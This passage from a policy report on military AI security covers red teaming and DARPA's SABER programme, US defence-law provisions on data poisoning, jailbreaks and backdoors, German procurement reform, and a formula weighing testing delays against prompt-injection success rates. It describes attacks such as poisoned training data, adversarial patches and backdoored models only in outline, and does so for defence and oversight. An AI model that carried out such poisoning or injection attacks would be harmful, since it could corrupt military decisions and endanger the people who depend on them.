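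The last resort is to work without the system. A unit that regularly practises with paper maps, radio reports and direct observation can switch off suspect software and keep operating, whatever the source of the problem. This would also make it less effective for an opponent merely to create doubt about the software. But practice takes time away from other training, and a small staff can't do by hand everything the software does. A staff could instead rehearse handling only its most important targets by hand. Paulus notes that changing suppliers is also difficult, because armies build complex procedures around particular products and train people to use them.

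### Red teams and SABER

A red team attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses before an enemy does. It could put patches on real vehicles, offer doctored photographs to the air force's buyers, and see at what stage, if any, the deception is detected. Red teaming is the only measure here that can test the whole chain from altered input to military decision, including the people who review the output. However, a red team can only find attacks it thinks of and has the skill to carry out, and people who know both machine learning and military operations are scarce.

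DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, judged that researchers had demonstrated many attacks on AI in laboratories, but that the armed forces had no established way to find out how much these attacks mattered in the field. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which became public in 2025, aims to fill this gap by building a model red team for military AI, with its own tools and methods. The team is meant to assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under operational conditions, using data poisoning and adversarial patches together with cyberattacks and electronic warfare.

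Nearly every experiment on military detectors raises that question, from the patches on RAND's Jeep to the poisoned truck pictures at TNO. DARPA's public description of SABER gives the program's aims and methods but no success rates. Reliable figures would be very useful for estimating s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, in a military system. But they would be just as useful to an opponent choosing where to attack, so DARPA has a good reason to keep the most interesting ones secret.

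Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, an earlier DARPA programme that Herpig mentioned, looked for defences rather than weaknesses. Armed forces need to look for both, as Nasr and colleagues showed by testing defences against prompt injection.

### What American law asks of suppliers

Congress sets rules for the Pentagon in a yearly defence authorisation act. The 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, contains two sections on AI security. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to set a policy for all the AI it uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the policy must address data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) records that the Pentagon had 180 days to write the policy and until 31 August 2026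 to report on threats and security measures.

Section 1513 requires the secretary of defence to develop a security framework and write it into the rules for contractors. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), lists data poisoning among the supply-chain risks. The framework has to cover a model's parameters and source code, the data used to develop it, and the software that tests whether it is trustworthy.

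This is close to Herpig's picture of the supply chain, but the law has limits. It applies to organisations that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI, so it may not cover a photographer who sold pictures to a contractor's data broker. Its definition also lists nothing that a deployed system observes, such as a repainted launcher or a web page. And it gives priority to the most capable AI systems that would most interest hackers. That makes sense for protecting a valuable language model from theft, but a simple detector on a cheap drone could easily get low priority.

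The defence authorization act for 2027 was still unfinished in early December 2026. In May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The House passed its bill in July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The House released its own version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot of automated tools for managing AI data security. These tools could help the Pentagon protect data it already holds, but would do little about tampering before delivery.

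In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill for companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), these companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and disclose suspected sabotage. They would have to report security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of determining that the problem was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

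This would tell the Pentagon much more about its largest suppliers than it could learn from testing their models. It would also reveal tampering that a company has discovered but would rather keep quiet about. But a company can't report a backdoor it hasn't found. The threshold also excludes small firms, and Paulus identifies small companies and small open-source projects as often poorly protected links in the software supply chain. Lowering the threshold would cover more of them, though a labelling firm with ten employees might give up military work rather than hire someone to write the reports.

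### Germany's missing owner

European armed forces buy much of their software from the same suppliers but have less influence over them. Paulus interviewed more than 65 experts about what the Bundeswehr could do. The study is about software in general, but most of its recommendations would apply to machine learning models too.

Paulus's first finding is that no single body is in charge of the Bundeswehr's software. At least eight share responsibility for it, from the ministry to a state-owned IT company. In the Dutch defence ministry, by contrast, one central office handles all IT procurement and manages software throughout its use. Paulus wants Germany to give the task to the Bundeswehr's chief information security officer, with enough staff and authority to win funding disputes. This change would be modest compared with training a national model, and it would make someone responsible for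 asking where a drone's training data came from before the drone enters service.

The Bundeswehr should then use its position as a customer. Paulus proposes standard contract clauses, procurement rules that require suppliers to list their components and disclose which vulnerabilities attackers can exploit, and changes to product liability law. Herpig had suggested a related approach, in which auditors would check every company in the machine-learning supply chain against a catalogue of security criteria at least once a year. A small firm that ran its tools on an approved cloud service would need an audit only for its own part.

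Neither proposal aims for maximum security. Paulus argues that a very safe product is useless if it lacks the functions soldiers need, costs too much or arrives too late. The Bundeswehr should therefore decide how much protection each product needs, and demand more for software that it uses on the battlefield or for classified information. The American law takes a similar risk-based approach. Setting requirements this way depends on knowing in advance which products matter, which is difficult when the army lacks a complete list of them.

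### How long to wait for a new model

In a strategy memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned models. The House committee's proposals for 2027 include a framework for rapid deployment of AI models alongside the programme for reporting incidents. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which covers the Pentagon's own programming, took effect in September.

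Thirty days leave little time to red-team a system, search it for backdoors or carefully examine a supplier's training data. The 2026 act doesn't settle whether speed or security takes priority, because it requires the secretary to weigh the benefit of better security against the harm of slowing AI development and deployment.

However, delay also creates security risks. Newer models often resist hostile text better than older ones. Slow approval also postpones repairs, such as retraining a model to recognise bombers with tyres on their wings. Staff who can't get a good model at work may be tempted to use one at home, where the armed forces have no control over what they type into it.

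Waiting another month pays only if

c · f · H > N · (s₁ − s₂) · h

On the left, c is the chance that the new version has a serious hidden flaw, f is the chance that another month of tests would find it, and H is the harm the flaw would do. On the right, N is the number of hostile texts the system reads in a month, s₁ and s₂ are the success rates of attacks against the old and new versions, and h is the average harm from one successful attack. On coding tasks, attacks succeed 2.09 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5. At those rates, a system that reads 1,000 hostile texts a month would suffer about 17 extra successful attacks if it kept the old model for another month. If c is 1 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the hidden flaw would have to be about 17,000 times as harmful as an average successful attack to justify the wait.

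That isn't impossible, since a successful injection may only spoil a summary, while a backdoor in a model that helps choose targets could affect a whole campaign. But extra testing time alone is a poor safeguard. If the tests can't find a backdoor, f in the formula is close to zero, and the Pentagon gains almost nothing by running them for longer. Better tests that raised f from 10 to 50 per cent would cut the required ratio to about 3,400.

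How long to wait before putting a new model into service therefore depends on its use. A model that summarises public news can reasonably go into service within 30 days of release if it has narrow permissions and staff can easily check its sources. A model that recommends targets needs more time, even if the same company released it on the same day. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a registry of tested and approved versions, and an owner could keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails. Releasing the new version to a few hundred users first would also expose many ordinary faults before they affected everyone, though probably not a backdoor.
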